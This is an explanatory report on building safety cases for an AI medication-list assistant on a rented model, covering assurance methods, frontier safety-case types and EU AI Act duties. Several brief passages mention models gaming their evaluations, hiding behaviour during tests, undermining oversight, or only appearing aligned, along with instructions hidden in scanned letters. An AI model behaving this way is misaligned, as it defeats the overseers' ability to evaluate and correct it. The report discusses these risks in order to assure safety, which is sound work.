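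Google DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for four months. The April reviewers objected that this limit was not tied to anything measurable. They also pointed out that the developer would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities that the safety case relied on the model lacking. For example, the case depended on the model not understanding its own situation well, but a better understanding would make it more useful to customers as an agent.

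RobotCorp tied its claim to a specific combination of model version, harness and permissions. The claim would last three months, but the company allowed for changes during that time. After any change to the combination, the agent could still suggest code but had to pass the tests again before adding any to a product. Barrett and colleagues note that ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, impose similar duties when a company modifies a system.

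In the hospital, the equivalent would be for staff to write the lists themselves after each update while the assistant drafted its own versions in the background for comparison. If this took four weeks and a new model arrived every ten weeks, the hospital would be without the assistant 40% of the time. It would be better to keep using the old version while testing the new one. The developer would have to announce changes in advance and keep the old version running long enough for the tests to finish, so a guaranteed overlap would be a valuable part of any handover.

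Repeating the tests would take less work than running them the first time. A pharmacist who spends ten minutes on each list needs 250 hours to prepare 1,500 correct answers, but the builder can reuse them for the next model. The builder should add some new cases each time, because otherwise it may gradually adjust its prompts to suit the old ones.

Going back to an earlier version doesn't undo the harm. RobotCorp would have to audit every product that contained the agent's code, and recall some of them if the audit failed. The hospital should record which model version drafted each list. If it later discovered that one version often left out blood thinners, it could contact the patients who had received the lists that version drafted.

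A model can also become unavailable. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. After such a withdrawal, a hospital that no longer had the staff or skills to write medication lists by hand would have to delay discharges or switch to a model nobody had tested in its application.

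## Combining both kinds of evidence in one safety argument

By this stage, the builder of the hospital assistant has a list of hazards, test results for the finished application, a measured miss rate for the pharmacist, and whatever information the model developer was willing to supply. The hospital manager who has to approve the assistant needs to know whether it is acceptably safe. The manager can't judge this from the results alone, so the builder writes a safety case, which explains why each result bears on what happens to a patient and lets other people check the reasoning. Several groups have proposed ways to structure a safety case, and a few have a place for the developer's evidence as well as the builder's.

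### Claims, reasoning and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram. Many use *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. Each shape in the diagram has a fixed meaning:

| Element | Meaning | Hospital example |
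|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that is either true or false | The assistant is acceptably safe for drafting discharge lists for adult patients |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | One named model version, complete electronic records, a pharmacist who checks every draft |
| Strategy | A way to break the goal into smaller ones | Consider each hazard in turn |
| Sub-goal | A narrower claim | Fewer errors with high-risk drugs reach patients than when doctors wrote the lists by hand |
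| Assumption | Something the argument takes for granted | The pharmacist has at least five minutes for each draft |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Results of 1,500 tests with high-risk drugs, and a count of planted errors that the pharmacist missed |

Safety arguments can easily leave out the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that offers evidence for the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument linking the two. In the hospital, 1,500 tests without an error support the sub-goal only if the test patients resemble the real ones and the scoring catches mistakes. Once the builder has written these conditions down, a pharmacist can object, for example, that the test records were much tidier than the ones on the ward.

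Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter method called *Assurance 2.0*. Its basic parts are claims, arguments and evidence, which correspond roughly to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions. As far as possible, each step should be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true too. For example, "the assistant controls every hazard on our list" does not imply "the assistant is acceptably safe", because the list may be incomplete. The builder would have to add a *side-claim* that the list covers all the important hazards, and support it with an account of how the team looked for them.

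The builder also searches for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and records them beside the relevant claims in the safety case. Suppose the builder claims that the pharmacist catches 90% of errors. A colleague might object that the pharmacist knew about the test and was unusually careful that week. The builder could test this objection by planting errors without warning and making sure that any the pharmacist misses are removed before the patient leaves. If the pharmacist then caught only 70%, the builder would have to lower the claimed rate. Some doubts will remain, and the builder has to explain why they are small enough to accept.

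The aim of Assurance 2.0 is an argument so thorough that no realistic new information would change the decision. An application built on a language model will probably fall short of that, because new kinds of failure may appear after release. The hospital can still use the record of doubts to decide what to monitor.

### The York modules and the BIG argument

A complete safety case for the assistant would be hard to read as a single diagram, and no one person knows enough to write all of it. GSN lets authors split the argument into modules that refer to one another. McDermid and colleagues used this feature in January 2025 to sketch a case with room for both upstream and downstream evidence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) developed the sketch further. "BIG" stands for balanced (it weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness),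 integrated (it connects the technical and social parts of the argument) and grounded (it builds on established engineering practice).

The BIG argument has four modules. The table applies them to the hospital assistant and shows what each module would supply to its neighbours.

| Module | Question for the hospital | Passed down to the next module | Passed up to the module above |
|---|---|---|---|
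| Ethics | Who benefits, who bears the risk, and is that fair? | The risk that the hospital will accept for each group of patients | (top of the argument) |
| System | Is the whole assistant safe enough on these wards, with its checks and its users? | A limit of 0.2% wrong drafts for high-risk drugs | The remaining risk for each group of patients |
| Purpose-specific model | Does the model meet that limit with this prompt and record search? | The need for a fixed version and a list of known weaknesses | The measured error rate and the kinds of record it covers |
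| General-purpose model | Has the developer dealt with the model's dangerous abilities and general failures? | (bottom of the argument) | Known failures, test conditions and notice of changes |

If the comparison program and the pharmacist each caught 90% of the errors that reached them, the 0.2% limit would allow 20 uncaught errors per million drafts for patients on high-risk drugs. If 5% of all patients take such a drug, as in the earlier example, that comes to one uncaught error per million discharges.

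Suppose the developer reports that a new version of the model overlooks more details in documents of over 50 pages. This information goes into the general-purpose module. The builder repeats its own tests and finds that 0.5% of the drafts for high-risk drugs are wrong, which exceeds the limit in the purpose-specific module. At the level of the system, the easiest solution is to have staff write the lists for all patients with long records. But these patients are often the oldest and sickest, and they would wait longer to go home. The question of whether that is fair belongs in the ethics module. The hospital can trace every step from the developer's report to the decision about these patients. Habli and colleagues consider this *traceability* essential for holding people to account.

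The ethics module is based on four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute benefits and burdens justly. Two of its narrower claims are that no group bears only the risks and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. The hospital might find that patients who speak little English are less likely to notice a mistake on their list, so the same error rate would put them at greater risk. It could then have a pharmacist go through the list with them and an interpreter.

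In the system module, the builder argues that the product is safe both within its intended conditions and when it operates outside them. The description of those conditions has to match what people actually do. Habli and colleagues cite a study of drug infusions in intensive care, where the official procedure required a written prescription before the drug was given. In emergencies, nurses sometimes gave the drug immediately and the doctor wrote the prescription later. An assistant that read only electronic prescriptions could miss a drug given this way, even though every part of it worked as designed.

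Habli and colleagues also attach separate *confidence arguments* to weak points in the main argument. For example, the main argument may include the claim that the assistant controls every identified hazard, while a confidence argument gives the team's reasons for thinking it has identified all the hazards. Confidence arguments serve much the same purpose as side-claims in Assurance 2.0.

### Models that the builder can't retrain

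Habli and colleagues illustrate the purpose-specific module with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. For the same patients, large dose changes appeared in 35% of the model's recommendations and 3% of doctors' decisions. The researchers then added a penalty for such changes during training and gave the model information about the previous dose. This reduced the share to 8%, still well above the doctors' figure. The example nevertheless links a clinical hazard to a specific line in the training code.

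The builder of the hospital assistant could not do this, because it rents its model. The York method for this module has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. The builder can carry out the first two and the last two. It can also justify its choice of test cases, but it has no access to the original training data and can't change how the developer trained the model. The data management and model learning stages would therefore be largely empty, or contain only what the developer chose to disclose.

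Feakins, Habli and Morgan address this situation in *What's Your Context* (2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They extend the BIG argument to builders who put closed general-purpose models into safety-critical products, such as clinical chat assistants and systems that explain a self-driving car's decisions. They warn that the way developers make these models can be too complex for established methods, which depend on a known context. They also restate the open problems and set out what such builders should consider upstream and downstream.

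The BIG argument has another gap at the bottom, in its general-purpose module, where the main claim is that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". Habli and colleagues adapted this structure from work on catastrophic risk, and their examples concern weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks. A developer could support the claim well without saying anything about omitted medicines. The hospital's builder could then link the two modules but would gain almost nothing useful from the link. The structure allows a broader definition of "unacceptable outcomes", but a developer would have to choose one that covered ordinary mistakes and then test for them.

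### Choosing the kind of argument

The BIG argument gives each piece of evidence a place but leaves much of the reasoning to the author. Lee and colleagues, whose method dates from January 2026, offer more help with that. They reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence that authors use. They also describe four patterns for problems that often come up with AI:

| Pattern | Problem | Possible use in the hospital |
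|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Nobody can list every hazard in advance | Explain each new kind of error, fix it, test again and update the safety case |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | There is no certain right answer | Compare the assistant with the old handwritten process |
| Continuous evolution | The model or its data keeps changing | Compare each new version with the last before switching |
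| Threshold comparison | Several limits apply at once and may conflict | Justify the balance between missed errors and false alarms |

Lee and colleagues want authors to state what kind of reasoning supports each claim. This is useful because a proof that the assistant can't reach the internet deserves more confidence than a guess based on a similar product. However, some of their examples are weak. In one, a new diagnostic tool has the same model architecture as a tool that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so they infer "by analogy" that the new tool is safe. But Encarnación and colleagues found that one model's benchmark scores differed between two interfaces, and Bean and colleagues found that people using a model did much worse than the model alone. An Assurance 2.0 reviewer would therefore record the new interface as a defeater.

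Lee and colleagues tried the marginal-risk pattern on a pilot system for evaluating companies' bids for government contracts. Normally two people score each bid independently. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them, using the bid, the policy documents and the scoring rules. Because nobody knows the correct score for a bid, they measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. In 200 synthetic cases, the rate was 2.8% for a person paired with GPT-4o and 3.0% for two people. They concluded that the organisation could safely adopt the new process.

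There is too little evidence for that. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case in 200, so we can't tell whether the AI was better or worse. Lee and colleagues had set an acceptance limit of 5% inconsistency, which would have allowed a process with two-thirds more inconsistency than the human one. Reviewers can also agree without being accurate. If the AI and the human reviewer both favoured well-written bids from large companies, they would often agree, but both would be unfair. The hospital would have the same problem if it measured only how often the pharmacist accepted the assistant's drafts.

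### Safety claims that software can check

People who write safety cases by hand may struggle to keep up with frequent changes to an AI product. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhao, proposes that software do much of the updating. In its Composable Assurance Framework, each test result becomes a "formal safety assertion", a small record with six fields: the property, a plain-language description, the measurement method, the result, a link to the evidence, and the test conditions. For the hospital, one record might state that the assistant included 99.8% of high-risk drugs in 1,500 test cases with a certain prompt and model version.

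The record also contains a digital fingerprint of the file it describes. If someone changes the file, the software detects that the fingerprint no longer matches and that the old result may not apply. This works well for the builder's own prompts, data and programs, but not for a rented model, because the builder has no file to fingerprint. The builder would have to rely on the model's developer to announce every change.

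Three rules determine how the records combine. Under *propagation*, a claim about one item leads to a claim about something made from it. Zhao gives the example of a collection of 8,000 documents that is 95% accurate, to which someone adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate:

*(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92*

The new collection is 92% accurate, but the answers based on it may not be. If the extra documents covered newly approved drugs and half of all questions were about those drugs, the documents used to answer questions would average 87.5% accuracy.

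Under *dependency*, one claim is valid only if others are. Zhao's example is a chatbot that counts as "truthful" if its data has the right certificate and its search finds the relevant document more than 90% of the time. Both conditions could hold even if the language model output a made-up fact found in none of the documents. The software would still report the chatbot as truthful, because it can check only whether the conditions are met, not whether they are the right ones.

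*Aggregation* covers parts that work side by side. Zhao's example is a pair of image or language models that vote on an answer. One scores 0.8 for robustness, the other 0.6, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. Zhao allows for other rules, such as a weighted average. Whether the minimum is really conservative depends on how the parts work together. If each score is the share of cases that a part gets right, the possible results are:

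| How the parts work together | Possible share of correct results | Share if their errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both have to be right | 40% to 60% | 48% |
| One is enough | 80% to 100% | 92% |

When both parts have to be right, the minimum rule gives the best possible result. In the hospital assistant, for example, the search has to find the right page and the model has to read it correctly. If the search succeeds in 80% of cases and the model in 60%, the minimum rule gives 60%. The builder should expect about 48%, and should plan for 40% until it has measured the two together.

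A harder case for the rule is two parts that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Suppose the record search returns every medicine on file, with a line through those the ward has stopped. It makes no mistakes and scores 1.0. The model copies medicines accurately from plain text and also scores 1.0. But the text loses its formatting between the search and the model, so the lines disappear and the model lists every stopped drug as current. The rule takes the lower of the two scores, so the combined system still gets 1.0 even though it gives the patient a dangerous list.

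No calculation from the two scores alone can tell the unsafe pair from a safe one, because a search and a model that work together flawlessly could get the same perfect scores. Someone has to test the combination. The framework allows this, because the builder can create a new record for the assembled assistant and set a rule that blocks its release until it has been tested. But the builder has to think of this, and the automatic calculation may make the extra test look unnecessary.

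Zhao demonstrates the framework with a prototype and a step-by-step example of a chatbot that answers from a set of documents. After release, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The software alerts the engineers because the rate exceeds a limit of 3%, and restores the previous version because it also exceeds a second limit of 4%. The figures are illustrative, so the example shows how the rules would operate but provides no evidence that they make a product safer. Restoring the previous version might not help in this example. The errors probably increased because users had begun asking about topics that the documents covered poorly, and the previous version would not cover those topics any better.

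Zhao acknowledges that some questions, such as whether a product is ethically acceptable, can't be answered with a score. For these, the paper suggests that the software block the product's release until an expert has signed a statement. The hospital could require a pharmacist's signature in the same way.

### How frontier researchers argue for safety

Researchers who study the most capable models have developed safety arguments of their own, mostly about catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues sort them into four types and expect developers to move down the list as models become more powerful:

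| Type | Claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Testers may overlook a method that an attacker finds |
| Control | The model could not do so with the existing safeguards in place | The safeguards have to withstand the best available attack |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | Its behaviour may change in new situations, or it may be pretending |
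| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers may share its weaknesses |

An inability argument is the most straightforward. Specialists work out how someone could use the model to cause a disaster, then design simpler tasks that anyone following those plans would have to master. They train the model on these tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. This reasoning doesn't suit the hospital, because any model that can write a medication list can leave something out.

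A control argument is much closer to what the hospital's builder needs, because the builder's safety case also depends on safeguards around a model that will sometimes fail. However, Clymer and colleagues assume an adversary who looks for the best way past the safeguards, and an omitted drug is not a deliberate attempt to get past them. The builder would need a control argument mainly for instructions hidden in scanned letters.

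Deference would mean asking another AI system whether the assistant is safe. McDermid and colleagues observe that the literature presents this as the most powerful type of argument, though it also seems the most prone to failures that both systems share, particularly if a model has learned to game its evaluation. This would be less of a concern if the two systems had different training data.

Clymer and colleagues give 16 examples of these arguments and rate each for practicality, strength and how well it would work for very powerful models. None gets the top rating on all three. They also describe how to assemble a complete safety case. The developer defines the whole system, including the people and ordinary software in it, and the outcomes to prevent. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts and assesses each part alone. Finally, it looks for ways interactions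 between the parts could cause harm. The developer could catch the lost formatting in the hospital at that step, whereas the minimum rule misses it.

Buhl and colleagues show that such a case can cover much more than one product. In their sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model for almost anything. The developer allows for a year of improvements in prompts and surrounding software, and for some additional training. Once progress uses up this margin, the developer must write a new safety case. This is sensible because a better harness can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

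### Whether the argument comes too late

Feakins and colleagues think this literature uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Their main objection is that its safety cases justify a finished model at release, on the grounds that the developer has looked for dangerous behaviour and not found it. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and tests, such as firing birds at an engine, are only one part of the argument.

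They also point out that frontier researchers recommend safety cases partly because other industries have used them, but that the record of aviation or nuclear power no longer supports the recommendation if those researchers leave out the practices those industries rely on.

Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers the danger that the model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction and the danger that it only appears to share its developer's aims. For each danger, the developer presents evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. To reduce the weapons risk, the developer would first filter dangerous information out of the training data. It couldn't remove all of it from so much text, so it would also train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards because that training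 is imperfect, and finally decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

The criticism fairly describes where most of the effort has gone, but it somewhat overstates the disagreement. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to withdraw approval if it doesn't. They add that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues note that some safety cases begin before anyone has built the system.

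The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Engineers specify what an aircraft should do and then build it, but Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Developers therefore still have to test a model, however carefully they trained it. A good record of development would complement the tests that Feakins and colleagues find insufficient, but could not replace them.

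Frontier researchers can also defend their focus on the model. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it makes little difference whether the amateur reaches it through a hospital assistant or a homework tool. The hospital can restrict its own product, but not the thousands of others built on the same model. Habli and colleagues largely accept this, although they insist that safety depends on context. They describe some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, as concerning in any setting. They would have developers ensure with high confidence that models don't behave in these ways, and leave the assessment of safety until someone has defined the use. This division seems sound, and it means the hospital's safety case can't replace the developer's.

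The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a more basic objection, doubting that safety cases are a good tool for frontier AI at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people think less clearly about the risk, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the versions that merely confirm a decision.

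Greenblatt's concern has some support from other industries. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review described how a safety case can become a paper exercise that does little for safety. A company that has spent a lot on a model has a strong reason to write a persuasive safety case, and so does the supplier of a hospital assistant. But a company that published its evidence without a safety case could also select the favourable parts, and readers would have no stated argument to criticise.

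One possible remedy is to have a second team write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend this, and McDermid and colleagues think it might have considerable merit for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because the British Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected the method, and because its inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both a favourable paper and the sceptical one, so the question is evidently unsettled even at York. Defeaters serve a similar purpose on a smaller scale. The hospital could ask a pharmacist who had no part in the project to list every reason to distrust the assistant, and then require the builder to answer each one.

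### OpenAI's plans for safety cases

OpenAI has since moved towards the longer view that Feakins and colleagues want. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard when each new level of ability brings new complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run training, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

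In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage from training to release. During research, the main protection is containing the model in an isolated environment. When staff begin using it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards address misuse and misalignment across all customers.

A safety case that followed the guidelines and covered all these safeguards would address much more of a model's life than a single release decision. But it would apply only to OpenAI's own model under OpenAI's own safeguards, and wouldn't include a hospital's records, prompts or pharmacists. The builder could therefore use it in the general-purpose module but would have to write the other three modules itself.

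### What people have tried on real products

The proposals differ a good deal in how far anyone has tested them:

| Proposal | What it offers | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Structuring Notation | A way to draw the argument | Long use in aviation and other industries |
| BIG argument (Habli and colleagues) | Places for both kinds of evidence | Separate examples for different modules, from a sepsis model to a satellite that detects wildfires |
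| Construction method (Lee and colleagues) | Types of argument and reusable patterns | One government pilot with 200 synthetic cases |
| Composable Assurance Framework (Zhao) | Automatic updates and checks | A prototype and an illustrative chatbot |
| Four argument types (Clymer and colleagues) | Arguments about catastrophic risk | Published sketches, and developers' early safety cases for real models |
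| Whole-life argument (Feakins and colleagues) | Evidence from development to use | One illustrative argument |
| OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases | Topics that a safety case for a training run should cover | First guidelines only, with a framework still in preparation in September 2026 |

Safety cases for AI products already exist. The 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed include a safety case for software that helps diagnose prostate cancer and another for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, but the AI in such products has a single purpose. None of the trials in the table follows a real application, built by one company on another company's general-purpose model, through all four York modules. The RobotCorp exercise came fairly close, since it used a developer's real safety case, but the customer was fictional. Habli and colleagues themselves call the need for case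 studies urgent.

The hospital's builder doesn't have to wait for them. It could draw its argument in GSN, divide the work according to the BIG modules, and use Zhao's records to flag any test that a new prompt or database has made out of date. It could also ask the hospital to measure the errors in handwritten lists before staff start using the assistant, because Lee and colleagues' marginal-risk pattern can't be applied without that figure. The general-purpose module would at first consist mostly of assumptions and unanswered defeaters, but it would still be worth including, because the hospital manager could see how much of the case depends on a model that nobody at the hospital or the software company can inspect.

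## Who is responsible for what

A safety case can show that evidence about the model is missing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply it. Whether the builder of the hospital assistant gets the evidence depends on the law, contracts, and what each organisation accepts as its responsibility.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a patient goes home with a list that lacks a blood thinner, and then has a stroke. People who ask who was responsible may mean quite different things. In *What's my role?* (2024), Ryan, Porter and colleagues separate four senses of the word:

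| Sense | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Having certain tasks and duties because of one's position | The pharmacist has to check each draft |
| Causal | Contributing to the outcome | The model left out the drug, and the comparison program raised no flag |
| Legal | Having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment | The hospital may have to compensate the patient |
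| Moral | Deserving blame or praise | A manager gave the pharmacist too little time |

The four kinds of responsibility don't always fall on the same party. An AI model can cause harm, but it isn't a moral agent, and a court can't hold it liable because it isn't a legal person. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake without having contributed to it.

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how far the senses of responsibility can diverge. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, and each time it lost the information about where the person was heading. Uber had deactivated an automatic braking system and did little to monitor whether the safety driver was paying attention. The driver was distracted and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors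 said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the civil case out of court, so no court decided how much of the responsibility was Uber's. Ryan and colleagues consider this a missed opportunity.

They worry that the person closest to an AI system will become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for outputs they didn't create and may not understand. In the hospital, that person would probably be the pharmacist.

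### Mapping responsibilities before an accident

Ryan and colleagues, most of them safety researchers at the University of York, propose a way to find such problems in advance. Their method builds on the formula "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where O is a decision, an action or an omission.

A team lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved in developing and using a product, the tasks they perform, and the data, documents or software they pass on. It then draws a diagram whose arrows show who performs each task, who uses the result, and who is subordinate to whom. The team goes through the diagram with guidewords, as in a HAZOP, to look for problems. For example, a task might be missing, late or incomplete, two people might be doing it in conflicting ways, or it might be assigned to someone unsuitable or overloaded. For each problem, the team works out the effect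 on safety and then adds, changes or reassigns tasks.

Ryan and colleagues tried this on a tool they were developing for people with type 2 diabetes. The tool uses recent test results to predict whether a patient has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, in the next six months. A doctor sees the prediction during a consultation and is free to disagree with it.

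As well as the consultation, the diagram covered the staff at many clinics who had entered the training data over the years and the various suppliers who had written the software tools. The guideword "insufficient" led the team to consider missing values in the data, which could make predictions worse for some groups of patients. The team therefore gave the AI developer the extra task of assessing the data and compensating for gaps where possible. Nobody was responsible for checking the software tools for bugs, so the team added that task too.

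Wrong predictions were harder to deal with. Most of the remedies were the doctor's responsibility. The doctor was expected to discuss the prediction with the patient, look at the tool's explanation and give priority to clinical expertise. Each remedy is sensible, but together they could overload the doctor and lengthen the consultation. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the tool may have increased the doctor's burden of risk.

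The pharmacist could face the same problem. If the hospital discharges 60 patients a day and each draft needs a five-minute check, the checks take five hours a day. A hospital that allows only two hours has given the pharmacist a duty that nobody could carry out properly.

The method's benefits remain largely unproven. Ryan and colleagues analysed their own tool, and no later incident has tested whether their diagram included the right problems. They also acknowledge that judgements about moral responsibility may be highly subjective. The diabetes example was easier than the hospital one in an important way, because the people drawing the diagram were also developing the AI. When they found a gap in the training data, they could assign themselves the job of dealing with it. The builder of the hospital assistant can write "reduce omissions in long records" beside the model developer's name,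 but the developer doesn't have to do it.

### Matching duties to abilities

It makes sense to give each duty to whoever is able to carry it out. For the hospital assistant, the result might look like this:

| Duty | Who can carry it out | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model omit fewer details | Model developer | Examples of omissions in real use |
| Test the whole assistant and choose its safeguards | Application builder | The model's known failures, and realistic patient records |
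| Decide which wards use it and how much time the pharmacist gets | Hospital | The builder's hazard list and test results |
| Check each draft | Pharmacist | Enough time, and a link from each line to the record |
| Withdraw a faulty model version everywhere | Model developer | Error reports from many hospitals |

The difficulty, shown in the last column, is that no single organisation knows both the model and how it is used. Assigning duties according to what each organisation can do therefore works only if each also has a duty to give the others the information they need.

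### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes both kinds of duty. Under the Act, an organisation is a *provider* if it develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and supplies it under its own name. So the model developer is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the assistant, and the hospital is the deployer.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, so that those companies understand what the models can and can't do. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says the Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" needed for this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These further duties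 depend on the model's capabilities, regardless of the use its developer intends.

The strictest duties for applications apply only to *high-risk* systems, a category that depends on how the system is used. AI in a medical device can count as high-risk if it is a safety component and the device needs a third-party assessment. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency. The definition still includes any AI whose failure would endanger health. A supplier would therefore struggle to avoid the rules by calling its assistant a time-saver, because a missing insulin entry can kill a patient. The assistant may not legally count as a medical device, but the rest of this example assumes that it is high-risk.

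The builder would then have to show that the assistant meets the Act's requirements. The hospital would have to use it as instructed and, as Singhal (2026) notes in *The Conscience Fallacy*, assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. A pharmacist who could not stop a discharge would lack that authority.

A deployer can also become a provider. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, lists three ways this can happen:

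- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, for example by renaming the assistant after the hospital. The Act leaves room for a contract to allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by removing the comparison program.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that told its staff to write medication lists with an ordinary chatbot could become a provider without writing any code.

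Changing the *model* can have a similar effect. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that significantly modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. As a rough test, a modification is significant if the retraining took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The hospital's builder is far below this threshold because it only writes prompts and connects the model to a record search.

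Article 25 also deals with the information that builders lack. When a new provider takes over an existing system, the original provider must supply technical documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". Someone who supplies a *model* for a high-risk application must sign a written agreement with the application's provider, specifying the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment named AI models in this rule and allowed authorities to fine companies that break either duty.

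The written agreement is the more important of the two for the hospital's builder, which develops its own product on a rented model. But the Act lets the parties decide what the agreement contains, as long as they follow the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and nobody has settled what that means for a list of a language model's failures. The rule also works badly for freely downloadable models. It exempts suppliers of other open-source components but not suppliers of general-purpose models, and it is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

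CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. The software company might rent the model through a cloud provider and get patient records from another firm's system. If the records arrived without their formatting, it would be unclear which supplier should have warned the software company.

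### Which duties apply in December 2026

The model developer's duties already apply, but most of the duties around the hospital assistant don't. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, and the July amendment give these dates:

| Date | What applies | Effect on the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models | The developer owes builders documentation |
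| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | Little that is specific to the assistant |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring | None, if the assistant is high-risk only as a medical device |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties of the builder and the hospital, and the written agreement |

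Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and instead refers developers of those models to a code of practice.

The delay is long for this industry. If Anthropic kept releasing a new model every ten weeks, it would release another eight before the written agreement became compulsory for medical devices.

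Some assistants may remain exempt from the rules for even longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. Replacing the language model seems like a significant change, since it can alter every draft, but a supplier might argue that the new model is only a newer component in the same design. The European Union's amendment doesn't specifically address this, so builders may not know whether a routine model update ends their exemption.

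The Commission can also limit the duties in Article 25, among others, for products whose sector's law already protects people equally well. It has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. Limiting the duties would spare makers of medical devices duplicate paperwork. But dropping the written agreement would be a mistake unless the sector's law obliges model developers to share the same information.

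### What contracts can pass on

A developer's terms of use can also shift responsibility. Under Article 25, the original provider of a system doesn't have to help a new provider if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. If a chatbot's terms include one such sentence, its developer may not have to disclose the chatbot's known failures to a hospital that uses it for medication lists anyway. The exception is reasonable if the developer really wants to keep its product out of hospitals, but less so if it advertises the chatbot to doctors.

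The text contains no such exception for the written agreement about a model. A developer could still refuse all medical customers, but it couldn't accept them and use that sentence to avoid the agreement.

Terms can also pass a task to the customer. Suppose the developer requires a qualified professional to review all medical output. This is a good safeguard, but it also gives the developer a defence if the pharmacist misses an omission, because the customer had promised to catch it. Whether the condition is fair depends on what the developer disclosed, since a hospital that expects an error in one draft out of 1,000 will plan the pharmacist's day differently from one that expects an error in one out of 50.

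A small software company can't negotiate much of its contract with a model developer that has thousands of customers. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish template terms for such contracts. These could help small companies, but developers would be free to ignore them.

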